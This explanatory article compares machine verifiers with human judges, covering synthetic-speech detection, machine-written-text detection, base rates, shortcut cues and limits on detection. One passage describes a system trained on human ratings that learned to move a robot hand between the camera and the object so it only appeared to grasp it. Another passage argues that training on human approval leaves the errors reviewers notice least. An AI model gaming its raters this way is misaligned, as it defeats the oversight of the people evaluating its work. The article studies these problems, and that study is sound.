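# When machine verifiers see flaws that human judges cannot

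## What it means for a machine to see a flaw that people miss

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), players of an online listening game correctly labelled 71.2% of synthetic voice clips and 64.1% of real ones. A software detector correctly labelled 94.5% of the same clips.

Software like this is a machine verifier, an automated system that examines an output and reports whether, or where, it is flawed. The output might be a recording, an essay, a program, a mathematical proof or an answer from an AI model. Spelling checkers and compilers have done simple versions of this job for decades. Verifiers matter more now because AI systems produce speech, text, code and research faster than people can check them, and some of that material is hard to check however much time people have. A human judge is a person who has to decide the same question as the verifier. Judges may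 be untrained, practised or expert, and their level of skill makes a large difference. The players in the listening game were members of the public who had chosen to take part.

A machine can outscore such judges for different reasons, and in some of those cases better-placed people might do just as well.

### Why people miss flaws

Some flaws are too subtle for people to perceive, and synthetic speech is the usual example. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, conclude that people cannot detect it reliably enough by ear under realistic conditions, and that short training in what to listen for brings modest gains. Detectors use cues that people have little reason to notice. Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, traced the decisions of three detectors to the moments in each recording that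 drove them, and found unusually clean silences, glitches inside single speech sounds, missing frequency bands and word endings without natural reverberation. When they blended the detectors' internal representations of the silences with the average for silence in genuine recordings, one detector accepted 99.99% of the fakes as genuine at its usual threshold.

Some of the cues described as "below perception" may be audible but unnoticed, though. The people who annotated them were speech researchers with headphones and a picture of the sound's frequencies, and they could often name the cue once the software had marked the spot.

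In a long or tedious task, people can also miss flaws they are able to see, because they don't look closely enough. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, over 11,429 reviews. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, and the typical size of the agents' submissions stayed flat, so easier work does not obviously explain the change. Less scrutiny doesn't necessarily mean more missed faults, however, because part of the rise in approvals could reflect reviewers learning, correctly, that most of the agents' code was fine.

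Other flaws are obvious to anyone who knows enough. A reader who doesn't know the mathematics cannot check a step in a proof, however long they spend on it, while a specialist may need a minute. So when a machine catches a flaw that untrained judges miss, that is weak evidence that people in general cannot see it. But experts miss many flaws too. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, which *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) uses as a human comparison, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

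Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect human expertise to fall further behind as AI agents take over research. The agents make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers have not learned to look for, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow. Training agents on human approval can make this worse, because the errors that survive will tend to be the ones people are worst at noticing. This is an argument, not a measured result. The mechanism does not require any intent to deceive, and it could worsen the other kinds of miss too.

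In other cases the judge cannot see the evidence. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of methods that train AI systems on people's ratings, describes a robotic hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. The raters saw flat images of a three-dimensional scene, and the system learned to move the hand between the camera and the object, which looked the same on screen as reaching for it. The survey is right to separate this problem from inattention and difficulty, because the raters needed a second camera angle rather than more care. Similarly, someone who reads an AI model's answer cannot see the computation that produced it.

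When a machine finds a flaw that people missed, it can mean several things. If people missed the flaw because they were bored, the machine's advantage is that it doesn't get bored. If the machine had evidence that people lacked, the result doesn't show what those people could do with the same evidence.

### The kinds of verifier

A trained discriminator, like the detector in the listening game, learns from labelled examples to separate two classes, such as real and synthetic speech. A critic is a language model that reads an output and describes specific errors in words. An execution test runs a program and records the result, such as a crash. A proof checker accepts a formal proof (written in a fully precise logical language) only if every step follows from fixed rules. An activation probe is a classifier that reads an AI model's internal numerical states instead of its text.

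Discriminators, critics and execution tests differ in what they return with a verdict. A discriminator usually returns a single score, which the user can only accept or reject. A critic returns a claim that someone can investigate. An execution test can return the input that crashes the program, and anyone can run it again. Evidence that others can confirm in this way is checkable evidence, and it matters a good deal once flaws are rare.

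### How anyone knows the flaw is there

To score a machine on flaws that people cannot see, researchers need ground truth, which is the correct label for each item, obtained independently of the judges under test. There are five common ways to get it, and each supports only some measurements.

The cleanest way to establish that a flaw exists without relying on human judgment is to know where each item came from. Müller and Choong drew their clips from collections that record which ones came from a speech synthesiser, so nobody had to hear the difference to label them. Because the labels are correct for both synthetic and real speech, researchers can count both misses and false alarms.

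Another way is to plant errors in existing work. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI reviewer caught 71. This method measures misses but not false alarms. The best system's reviews contained 512 comments, and nobody established how many of the comments on other matters were right. The score also depends heavily on which errors the experimenter plants. The models quickly exhausted Litvak's first batch, and making the test hard enough required deleting material as well as inserting mistakes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded planted errors by severity and found that almost every system detected blatant errors at a higher rate than subtle ones.

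Running a program can confirm many of its faults. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, relied on AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program accesses memory it should not. All 112 faults that an earlier model had reported in the Firefox browser proved real. The same kind of check confirmed a fault in the video library FFmpeg that human reviewers had overlooked since 2010. A crash shows that a fault exists, but a run without a crash is very weak evidence that the program has no faults.

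In mathematics, a counterexample serves the same purpose as the crash. A formal proof goes further by ruling out errors in the reasoning, although someone may still have formalised the wrong statement.

The last source is later confirmation by the author. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) counted an error only if the flawed paper's own authors had admitted it, by withdrawing the paper or by acknowledging a reader's public comment. That left 91 errors in 83 papers. Unlike planted errors, these are real mistakes. But somebody had to notice each one before it could be counted, so a test of this kind cannot contain flaws that nobody has found.

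### Catch rate, false alarm rate, precision and AUROC

The catch rate is the share of flawed items that a judge or verifier flags. Papers also call it recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. Specificity, a common term in medicine, is one minus the false alarm rate. Precision is the share of flags that are right. The players in the listening game had a catch rate of 71.2%. They were right about 64.1% of real clips, so their false alarm rate was about 36%.

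Catch rate and precision often need different experiments. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a critic on published AI papers and checked 316 of its flags by hand. They judged 263 to be genuine mistakes, a precision of 83.2%, though the sample contained only papers in which the critic had already flagged something potentially serious. This check could not measure how much the critic had missed, so they inserted 90 errors into copies of papers they had co-written and found a catch rate of 60%.

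Son and colleagues treated their list of confirmed errors as complete and scored every other flag as a false alarm. They thought it highly unlikely that models were finding genuine errors outside the list. But the list holds barely more than one error per paper, while Bianchi and colleagues' critic flagged an average of 4.7 possible errors per paper, and most of the flags they checked were real. Son and colleagues' assumption now looks doubtful for strong critics, so precision on such a test is better read as a lower bound.

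Many verifiers give each item a score, and the user picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more flaws but raises more false alarms. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

Human judges can have a decent AUROC and still miss more than half the flaws at the threshold in use. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated how far they agreed with an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Some of the assessments contained planted errors. Experts agreed less with a flawed assessment than with a correct one 77% of the time, for an AUROC of 0.77. When only low ratings counted as flags, they caught 44% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%.

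### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are flawed. A human judge has a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 35%, close to the figures for the listening game. A verifier has a catch rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| | Flawed items flagged (of 100) | Sound items flagged (of 9,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 70 | 3,465 | 2.0% |
| Machine verifier | 95 | 495 | 16.1% |

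The verifier is far better on both counts, but about five in six of the items it flags are still sound, because sound items greatly outnumber flawed ones. It flags 5% of the 9,900 sound items, which is 495, and 95% of the 100 flawed items, which is 95.

Before anyone looks, the odds that a given item is flawed are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the catch rate divided by the false alarm rate. That factor is 2 for the human judge and 19 for the verifier, which gives odds of 2 to 99 and 19 to 99. When flaws are rare, precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Raising the verifier's catch rate to 100% would lift its precision only to about 17%. For half its flags to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1%.

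In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) does the same calculation for a detector of AI-written essays. If half of the essays are AI-written instead of one in a hundred, the precision of the same detector rises from about 16% to 95%. A precision figure from a test set with equal numbers of each class therefore doesn't apply to a setting where flaws are rare.

The invented judge is unrealistic in one respect, because it catches 70% of flaws however rare they are. Real people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites experiments in which untrained observers missed 40% or more of targets that appeared in at most a tenth of images. It gives miss rates at work as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. *The role of feedback in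 the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts actual prevalence in cancer screening and airport checks well below 1%.

Even trained radiologists and airport screeners show the low-prevalence effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as stubborn. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only mixing in bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback raised detection, but it also raised false alarms. Half the clips in the listening game were fake, so its players' scores may not predict how people would do if fakes were rare.

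A verifier with low precision can still be useful. In the example, it cuts the pile from 10,000 items to 590, which include 95 of the 100 flaws. Whether that is worth having depends on how much work it takes to check the 590, and checkable evidence reduces that work. The model that Carlini and colleagues tested runs the program to confirm or rule out a suspected fault before reporting it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) records that outside security firms, with some help from the company's own staff, later assessed 1,752 of the model's reports that it had rated high or critical in severity, and 90.6% described real faults.

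### Where an output came from and whether it is wrong

A synthetic voice is not an error. A cloned voice can read out a true statement with its owner's consent, and a person can write an essay that is false from beginning to end. Detectors of synthetic speech and machine-written text address origin. Critics, execution tests and proof checkers address error. (An activation probe for lies fits neither description well, because it looks for a model stating what its internal states mark as false, and an honest mistake would not count.)

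People most readily confuse machine-written text with false text when the subject is fake news. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether detecting one also detects the other in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. They had a language model add answers to questions about CNN articles and labelled each answer true or false by hand, so the true and false answers came from the same machine. A classifier based on writing style could detect even a single machine-written sentence in a human-written article with high accuracy, but it was only 71% accurate at separating true answers from false ones. In a second test, they added or removed negations in New York Times articles. With two changes per article, the classifier's accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing.

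The models are old, but the explanation does not depend on their age. People's style tends to shift when they lie, while a language model's style stays much the same whether a sentence is true or false. Access to outside sources did help human readers in the same study, which is consistent with this explanation, because checking a claim requires facts that style alone doesn't provide.

Even as evidence about origin, a detector's finding supports less than it seems to. Schnell argues that each step from "this text resembles machine writing" to "a machine produced it", to "this student used AI", to "this student broke the rules" needs further evidence. A detector may help with the first two, but it cannot show whether the student used a grammar tool that the instructor had allowed.

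## Detecting synthetic speech

Software can make synthetic speech by reading text aloud in a chosen voice (text-to-speech) or by making a recording of one speaker sound like another (voice conversion). Detectors usually handle both. They are trained discriminators, so they depend on collections of clips labelled real or synthetic. The best-known collections come from ASVspoof, a series of competitions that grew out of efforts to protect systems that verify people by voice. Quirks in those collections explain a good deal about where detectors succeed and fail.

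### How a detector works

A common design combines a large speech model with a small classifier. Tak, Todisco and colleagues built one version in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (2022), and the detector in Müller and Choong's listening game has the same two parts.

The input is a waveform, a list of 16,000 numbers for each second of sound. Tak and colleagues crop or repeat each clip to about four seconds, or 64,600 numbers. The first part of the detector is wav2vec 2.0, a neural network already trained only on real speech, in 128 languages. During that training, the software hides stretches of a recording, and the network has to pick the missing content from a set that includes decoys. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the right answers come from the recordings, so nobody has to label them. For every 20 milliseconds of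 a new clip, the network outputs 1,024 numbers that describe that moment in context.

The second part is a classifier introduced in *AASIST* (2021). It condenses the speech model's output into two sets of points, one for moments in time and one for frequency bands (or, after wav2vec 2.0, the learned features that replace them). Each set forms a graph, a network of connected points. The classifier updates each point with a weighted mix of the others, using learned weights, in a step called graph attention. It then scores the points, keeps the higher-scoring half and joins the two graphs so that it can relate an oddity at one moment to an oddity in one band. Finally, it reduces the remaining points to 160 numbers and computes a score from them.

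The detector labels a clip real or fake by comparing its score with a threshold. Papers usually summarise a detector's performance as an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real clips wrongly flagged. Random guessing has an equal error rate of 50%.

Tak and colleagues trained both parts together on fakes from six synthesis systems, then tested the detector on a set with fakes from more than 100 algorithms. The best version with wav2vec 2.0 had an equal error rate of 2.85%, compared with 20.04% for the best version with conventional sound filters.

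The elaborate classifier seems to matter much less than the speech model. When Tak and colleagues replaced the classifier with a far simpler one, the error on that set rose only to 4.38%. In *SpAArSIST*, Firc, Staněk and colleagues (2026) replaced the graph with a plain average of the features. The error rose from 4.49% to 4.72% on ASVspoof 5, the collection they had trained on, and fell slightly on a different one. They also noticed that one of the attention steps in widely used public code is already close to a plain average.

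Such a detector can use traces such as the clean silences, missing frequency bands and brief glitches described earlier. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) explains that some synthesisers output exact zeros during pauses. A real recording keeps the faint sound of the room, so a detector can tell the two apart, but a listener is likely to hear both simply as pauses.

### The 2026 listening study

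In Müller and Choong's game, players listened to one clip at a time, as often as they liked, and marked it real or fake. The game then showed the correct answer and the detector's answer. The fakes came from 138 synthesis systems, and 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments. As noted earlier, the players scored 71.2% on fakes and 64.1% on real clips, while the detector scored 94.5%.

*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) provides a baseline from an earlier version of the game, which tested 472 players on 13 systems. Müller and Choong report that those players correctly identified 72.9% of fakes and 72.7% of real clips. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the artefacts of synthesis about as well as before, but have grown more suspicious of all recorded speech.

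The study's numbers don't quite support this. Suspicion alone would have made players flag more fakes as well as more real clips. But players caught a slightly smaller share of fakes, and the share of real clips they wrongly flagged rose from about 27% to 36%, so the players in 2026 were worse at telling the two apart. More realistic fakes would have that effect. Consistent with this, players caught 65.4% of fakes from the newest kinds of system and commercial services, compared with 74.9% of those from older designs.

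The source of the real clips also changed, from ASVspoof 2019 alone in 2021 to three collections in 2026. One of these, In-the-Wild, contains recordings of public figures made under uncontrolled conditions, and some of those recordings may sound odd. The later study also included anyone who had played at least five rounds, while the earlier one required ten, and players improve with practice. In 2026, players averaged 67.0% in their first five rounds and 71.0% after fifteen, with no further gain beyond about twenty. These changes to the test could therefore explain part of the drop in accuracy on real speech.

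The type of synthesiser made a large difference:

- Players caught only 61.3% of fakes from commercial services, on which the detector stayed at 90% or above.
- They caught 65.9% of fakes from autoregressive language models, which build speech piece by piece in the way a chatbot builds text. The detector fell to 83.7% here.
- The detector did almost as badly, at 84.7%, on diffusion systems, which build speech by gradually removing noise.
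- Players did better on older sequence-to-sequence systems (75.4%), on flow-matching systems (76.8%) and on the fakes from ASVspoof 5 (85.9%).

The paper's abstract reports that the detector scored over 94.5% "across all conditions", but 94.5% is an average, and the detector scored lower than that on these two families. It exceeded 99% on four of the ten families.

Several features of the design favour the machine. The game played fakes from a given system more often if players had done badly at detecting them. With the settings of the 2021 version, a system that players caught half the time came up about 13 times as often as one they caught 99% of the time. This made the game more informative, but it selected clips that are hard for people without also selecting ones that are hard for the detector. Players were also self-selected and used whatever headphones or speakers they had.

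Müller and Choong used their own detector, trained partly on internal data, and do not report whether that training included speech from the systems in the test. If it did, the 94.5% figure is weak evidence of how well the detector would do on a new system. Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic speech.

The study also does not establish how well skilled listeners can detect synthetic speech. Players who rated their own computing skills as expert scored about four percentage points higher than the rest, but that rating did not measure listening skill. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which used voices its participants did not know, suggests that phoneticians or friends of the speaker might do better, but it did not test either group.

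### When people keep up

Two earlier studies found that human listeners did better. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, played English or Mandarin clips to 529 untrained people. Those who judged one clip at a time correctly identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the real clips. Hearing five examples of fakes beforehand improved accuracy by less than four percentage points. People did much better when they heard a real and a fake version of the same sentence side by side, picking the fake 85.6% of the time, but the real version is rarely available outside an experiment.

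Individual listeners had an AUROC of 0.74, or 0.76 if they had heard examples. When Mai and colleagues averaged the confidence-weighted answers of everyone who had heard a clip, the AUROC rose to between 0.94 and 0.96. That is close to the 1.00 they measured for detectors tested on the same voice and synthesiser they were trained on, which is about the easiest test for a detector. Detectors trained on other collections had an AUROC of 0.25.

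This last figure is well below chance. These detectors usually rated real speech as more suspicious than fake speech, so whatever cue they had learned now indicated the wrong class. Mai and colleagues attribute the failure to changed conditions in the test audio, but the speaker, the synthesiser and the recording conditions all changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The detectors also had an older design, without self-supervised speech features.

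Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Better Be Computer or I’m Dumb*, compared people and detectors clip by clip. They recruited 1,212 native English speakers in the United States, had three people judge each clip and took the majority verdict. The machine figures are averages over four detectors. On clips from ASVspoof 2021, half of them fake, the totals were nearly equal but the errors were different:

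| | Majority of three listeners | Average of four detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (1,700 fakes) | 67% | 84% |
| False alarm rate (1,700 real clips) | 15% | 28% |
| Overall accuracy | 76% | 78% |

On a second collection, WaveFake, people scored 70% and the detectors 74%. On a third, FakeAVCeleb, which contains imitations of celebrities, people scored 86% and the detectors 74%. People and detectors were both wrong on only about 6% of the ASVspoof clips. This matters for combining them, which a later section covers.

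A judge who says "real" whenever in doubt will do well on real clips and badly on fakes, however good their hearing, so the table does not show that people are especially good at recognizing real speech. Warren made roughly this point to the University of Florida's *Listen carefully*, saying that unsure people lean towards "real" because that is what they are used to hearing, while detectors lean towards "fake" because they have learned mostly from fakes. A different threshold would have changed how the detectors' errors were split between real and fake clips. Averaging the four detectors, three of which were baseline models, also hides how the strongest one did.

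Listeners' bias toward answering "real" or "fake" also varies between studies. In both Mai and colleagues' experiment and the 2026 game, listeners were more accurate on fakes than on real clips, the reverse of what Warren and colleagues found. The wording of the question may explain some of the difference, because Warren and colleagues avoided the word "deepfake" and asked only whether a clip was human or computer generated. Many of their participants also had outdated ideas about the technology, taking a British accent, a breath or laughter in the background as proof of a human speaker.

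In more recent studies, the performance of unaided listeners ranges from poor to good. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that people identified AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), hard-of-hearing participants scored 90.0% on deepfakes in which only the sound was manipulated, and hearing participants did about as well. Because these results differ so much, accuracy probably depends more on the choice of fakes than on any general level of human ability.

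The nearest thing to a new test of pooled listening is Erscoi and Kinnunen's *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), in which 47 people marked the suspect passages in 20 clips, some real, some synthetic and some a mixture. Pooling helped little, and the group's equal error rate was 41%. Participants marked just 8.3% of the running time of the fully synthetic clips, and the group classified all five of these as only partly synthetic. But this task is much harsher than a verdict on the whole clip, because someone who hears one glitch, correctly concludes that the voice is fake and marks only the glitch would score as missing nearly everything else. So the study doesn't overturn Mai and colleagues' result, which still needs a direct replication with current fakes.

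The same participants rated synthetic voices as lower in quality than real ones, even though they failed to mark them as synthetic. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech without improving their answers. Listeners evidently do register some of the relevant differences, so it is too strong to say that people cannot hear them. At least part of their difficulty is in turning a vague impression into a correct verdict.

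### The silence shortcut

A detector can also score well for reasons that have little to do with synthesis. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that real clips in ASVspoof 2019 had longer silences at the beginning and end than most of the fakes. This was because developers usually build text-to-speech systems to start and stop without a pause, while people making recordings leave gaps.

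To measure how much the opening silence helps identify synthetic speech, they trained a small network on only the length of that silence in each clip. The network had an equal error rate of 15.1%, or about 85% accuracy.

The researchers then checked whether full detectors relied on the same cue. Three detectors with access to whole clips had error rates between 5.9% and 8.3%. When the researchers trimmed the silence from both training and test clips, the rates rose to between 26% and 27%. When they trained a detector on untrimmed clips and trimmed only the test clips, its error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. Researchers call a cue like this a shortcut, meaning that it separates real from synthetic speech in one collection but may be useless or misleading elsewhere. A fraudster could defeat a detector that relies on this cue by adding half a second of room noise.

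Silence can be a valid cue because what it contains, such as microphone noise or a run of exact zeros, can reveal how someone made the clip. Its length, however, is an accident of how someone assembled the collection.

The silence shortcut also affects comparisons between people and machines over time. Müller and Choong report that their 2021 detector was 95.5% accurate and beat people by more than 20 percentage points in both studies. But the 2021 paper reports about 95% for a simple detector that used the shortcut. When Müller, Pizzi and Williams trimmed the silences and used a stronger detector, it performed much like the human players. Both were right only 50% to 60% of the time on two advanced text-to-speech systems, and both did very well on three others. The detector did poorly on one system that people found fairly easy. That system's developers had trained it against a discriminator,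 which may have removed the traces that machines detect and left some that people can hear.

The problem persists with newer speech models. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) used ASVspoof 2019 clips to train a small classifier on features from each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a relative of wav2vec 2.0. Trimming silence from only the test clips raised the equal error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. For three of the layers, training on trimmed clips, which removes the shortcut, lowered the error on In-the-Wild recordings, even when those recordings were untrimmed.

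Better training data can help detectors rely less on shortcuts. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 trimmed non-speech intervals and evened out the loudness of clips to reduce such shortcuts, according to *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026). *Evidence Subspace Projection* (2026) found that further training on ASVspoof 2019 made a speech model rely more on them, while training on the more varied ASVspoof 5 made it rely less on them, although it still relied somewhat on silence.

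Another approach is to make the shortcut visible. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes a detector with separate components for named artefacts, plus one that responds only to the length of silences. On ASVspoof 2019, the silence component alone gave strong evidence against some synthesis systems and almost none against others. This approach works only for shortcuts somebody has already thought of.

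### Synthesis systems the detector has not met

Even a detector that doesn't rely on shortcuts learns the errors of particular synthesisers, and the next synthesiser may make different ones. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, calls this a fundamental problem of the field, along with the fact that every detector flags some genuine speech. The drop in performance can be severe. Tak and colleagues note that the equal error rate of the best official baseline for one part of ASVspoof 2021 rose from 0.55% on development clips to 9.26% on the final test.

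Unfamiliar synthesisers explain only part of drops like that, because the final test also sent the audio through telephone-style transmission. Tak and colleagues' results help to separate the two effects. Before they added artificial noise to the training clips, their detector's error ranged from 0.26% to 7.84% across seven transmission conditions. With the noise, it was below 1% in all seven. But the right noise depends on the setting. On compressed audio, the error was 6.64% with noise chosen to imitate telephone lines and 2.85% with noise chosen to imitate compression.

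In the newest results, Firc and colleagues' standard detector, which uses wav2vec 2.0 features with the graph classifier, had an equal error rate of 4.49% on ASVspoof 5 and 4.64% on In-the-Wild, which was not used in its training. They also tested 21 variants with small changes to the classifier. Two of these had similar error rates on ASVspoof 5, 4.98% and 5.27%, but on In-the-Wild the first had 25.4% and the second 2.3%. The ASVspoof 5 results were therefore almost no help in predicting the first variant's fivefold increase in errors. Because Firc and colleagues could compare the variants on In-the-Wild itself, the best figures there somewhat understate the error rates to expect on new recordings.

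In-the-Wild also dates from 2022, so a low error rate on it doesn't show that a detector can handle the speech of 2026. The best evidence here on newer speech is Müller and Choong's breakdown, which draws heavily on MLAAD, a collection of fakes from many recent systems. The detector's accuracy was 83.7% on autoregressive language models and 84.7% on diffusion systems, still far above players' overall accuracy. These figures are probably at the upper end of what to expect on new systems, since the detector may have trained on some of the systems in the test.

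Equal error rates also leave out the difficulty of setting a threshold in advance, as a user must, because researchers find it afterwards using the labels. Firc and colleagues quantified the difference with a measure that combines misses and false alarms. One detector variant ranked the clips in In-the-Wild very well, with an equal error rate of 2.38%, but at the threshold set in advance its combined error was about twelve times what the best threshold would have given. A user can correct part of this by running the detector on genuine recordings from their own setting and adjusting the threshold until few of them trigger it. Keeping false alarms low matters most where fakes are rare. The catch rate on a new synthesiser remains unknown until someone has collected examples of its output.

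## Detecting machine-written text

A detector of machine-written text has only the words, their order and the punctuation to work with, without the background noise or missing frequency bands that can reveal the origin of audio. Readers can see all the same evidence, but software did better than they did in early tests because the two relied on different features of the text.

### What readers miss and software notices

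A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampling method then picks one. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, compared three sampling methods using GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI:

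- Untruncated sampling can pick any token, in proportion to its probability. Each unlikely token has a tiny chance, but there are so many of them that the model regularly picks one, and the result can be an odd phrase or a contradiction.
- Top-k sampling picks only from the k most likely tokens, in this case 40.
- Nucleus sampling picks only from the likeliest tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, in this case 96%, so the number of candidates changes from step to step.

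For each method, they trained a classifier on about 250,000 machine-written samples and as many excerpts from web pages. The classifier was a version of BERT, a language model designed for analysing text. The human judges were university students who had gone through ten examples as a group. On passages of 192 tokens, these were the shares they labelled correctly:

| Sampling method | BERT classifier | Classifier that only counts words | Students |
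|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Nucleus | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| Untruncated | 79% | 59% | 71% |

Top-k sampling removes the odd word choices that readers notice, and the students were worst at detecting text produced with it. But it also overuses common words. The 500 most common tokens made up as much as 80% of the top-k text, while in human writing it took at least 1,100 tokens to reach the same share. A classifier that counted words and ignored their order was 15 points more accurate than the students. Ippolito and colleagues conclude that people look for errors of meaning while software detects unusual word statistics, so a sampling method that fools people can make text easier for software to detect.

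The students' scores don't fit this explanation perfectly. Under it, they should have found untruncated text easiest to judge, but they found nucleus text easiest. The whole experiment had only 475 judgments, so that gap could be due to chance. Untrained online workers judged the same passages and were right about half the time. The students may have done better because they had seen ten examples, or because they read more carefully.

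A classifier trained on text from one sampling method did poorly on text from another, much as speech detectors do with unfamiliar synthesisers.

### Likelihood tests, trained discriminators and prompted models

A likelihood test runs a text through a language model and records how probable the model finds each token, given the tokens before it. Adding up the logarithms gives the log-likelihood of the text:

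log p(text) = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + log p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) + …

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Language models tend to write predictable text, which has low perplexity, so the simplest test flags any text whose perplexity is below some threshold. This test needs labelled examples only to set the threshold.

The obvious problem is that people also write predictable prose. DetectGPT, a test from 2023, corrects for some of this by comparing a text with altered versions of itself. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) explain the principle in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. The software makes many small changes to the text and calculates

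d = log p(text) − average of log p(altered versions).

A model's own output tends to sit near a local peak of its probabilities, so most changes make it less likely. As a result, d, the difference between the original's log-probability and the average for the changed versions, is large. Changes to human writing lower the likelihood less consistently. A predictable subject raises both log-probabilities, so it has less effect on d. Binoculars, another widely used test, compares the probabilities from two related language models.

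Other text detectors are trained discriminators, like those for speech. One is Pangram, a commercial detector that appears in much of the recent research. The research group Epoch AI, which tested Pangram in 2026, notes that it does not use perplexity. Its makers credit its low false alarm rate to "hard-negative mining", finding human texts that the detector gets wrong or nearly wrong and training on more like them. Pangram also labels stretches of a long document separately. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) uses these labels to score whole books by the share of stretches that Pangram does not label as human. GPTZero, a competitor, relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies across the text.

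Another method is to show a text to a general-purpose language model and ask whether a person or a machine wrote it. This worked poorly until recently. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a guidebook of telltale signs. The best version caught 78% of machine-written articles but wrongly flagged 10.7% of human-written ones.

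### How overlap limits every detector

If a person and a model could both have written the same text, no detector can determine with certainty which of them did. Schnell works out what this implies for a perfect detector, one that is given the probability of every possible text coming from each source.

Call these probabilities P_H(x) for the human source and P_A(x) for the AI. The perfect detector picks whichever source is more likely to have produced text x. How often it succeeds depends on the total variation distance between the sources:

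TV = ½ × the sum over all texts of |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of human texts that the detector correctly passes. Its highest possible value is (1 + TV)/2.

For example, suppose that every text is either plain or quirky. The model writes plainly 60% of the time, people do so 40% of the time, and their texts differ in no other way. TV is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The best rule is to flag plain texts, which catches 60% of the machine's texts and passes 60% of the human ones. This 60% accuracy is the most the formula allows, so no algorithm can do better.

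The limit is stricter when false alarms must be rare. The catch rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, so with a TV of 0.2 and a false alarm rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of machine texts.

More text from the same source can raise the limit on a detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector is right 60% of the time on both human and machine text. If it judges 25 independent texts from one source, such as posts from a single account, a majority vote would be right about 85% of the time. With 101 texts, the vote would be right about 98% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if the distributions of human and machine text differ at all, the best detector's error falls towards zero as it gets more independent samples. The number of samples it needs can grow as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation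 distance between the two distributions, so halving TV can quadruple the number needed.

Sentences in a single essay are not independent, so this result doesn't carry over directly to longer texts. Schnell points out that extra text cannot make the perfect detector worse, but that its error need not approach zero. In practice, detectors do better on longer texts. Ippolito and colleagues' classifiers for nucleus and untruncated sampling went from 55% accuracy on the shortest excerpts to about 81% on the longest. The three commercial detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* all lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth.

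TV also has no single value. Schnell stresses that a novelist, a schoolchild and a scientist writing in a second language do not write alike, and that a model's output changes with its version and its prompt. Epoch AI measured how the prompt affected three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. When frontier models (the most capable models available) wrote from a short, plain prompt, each detector missed at most two of 297 passages. When the models read five passages by a particular author and imitated that author, the detectors missed between 10% and 18%. In scientific writing they missed 24% to 29%.

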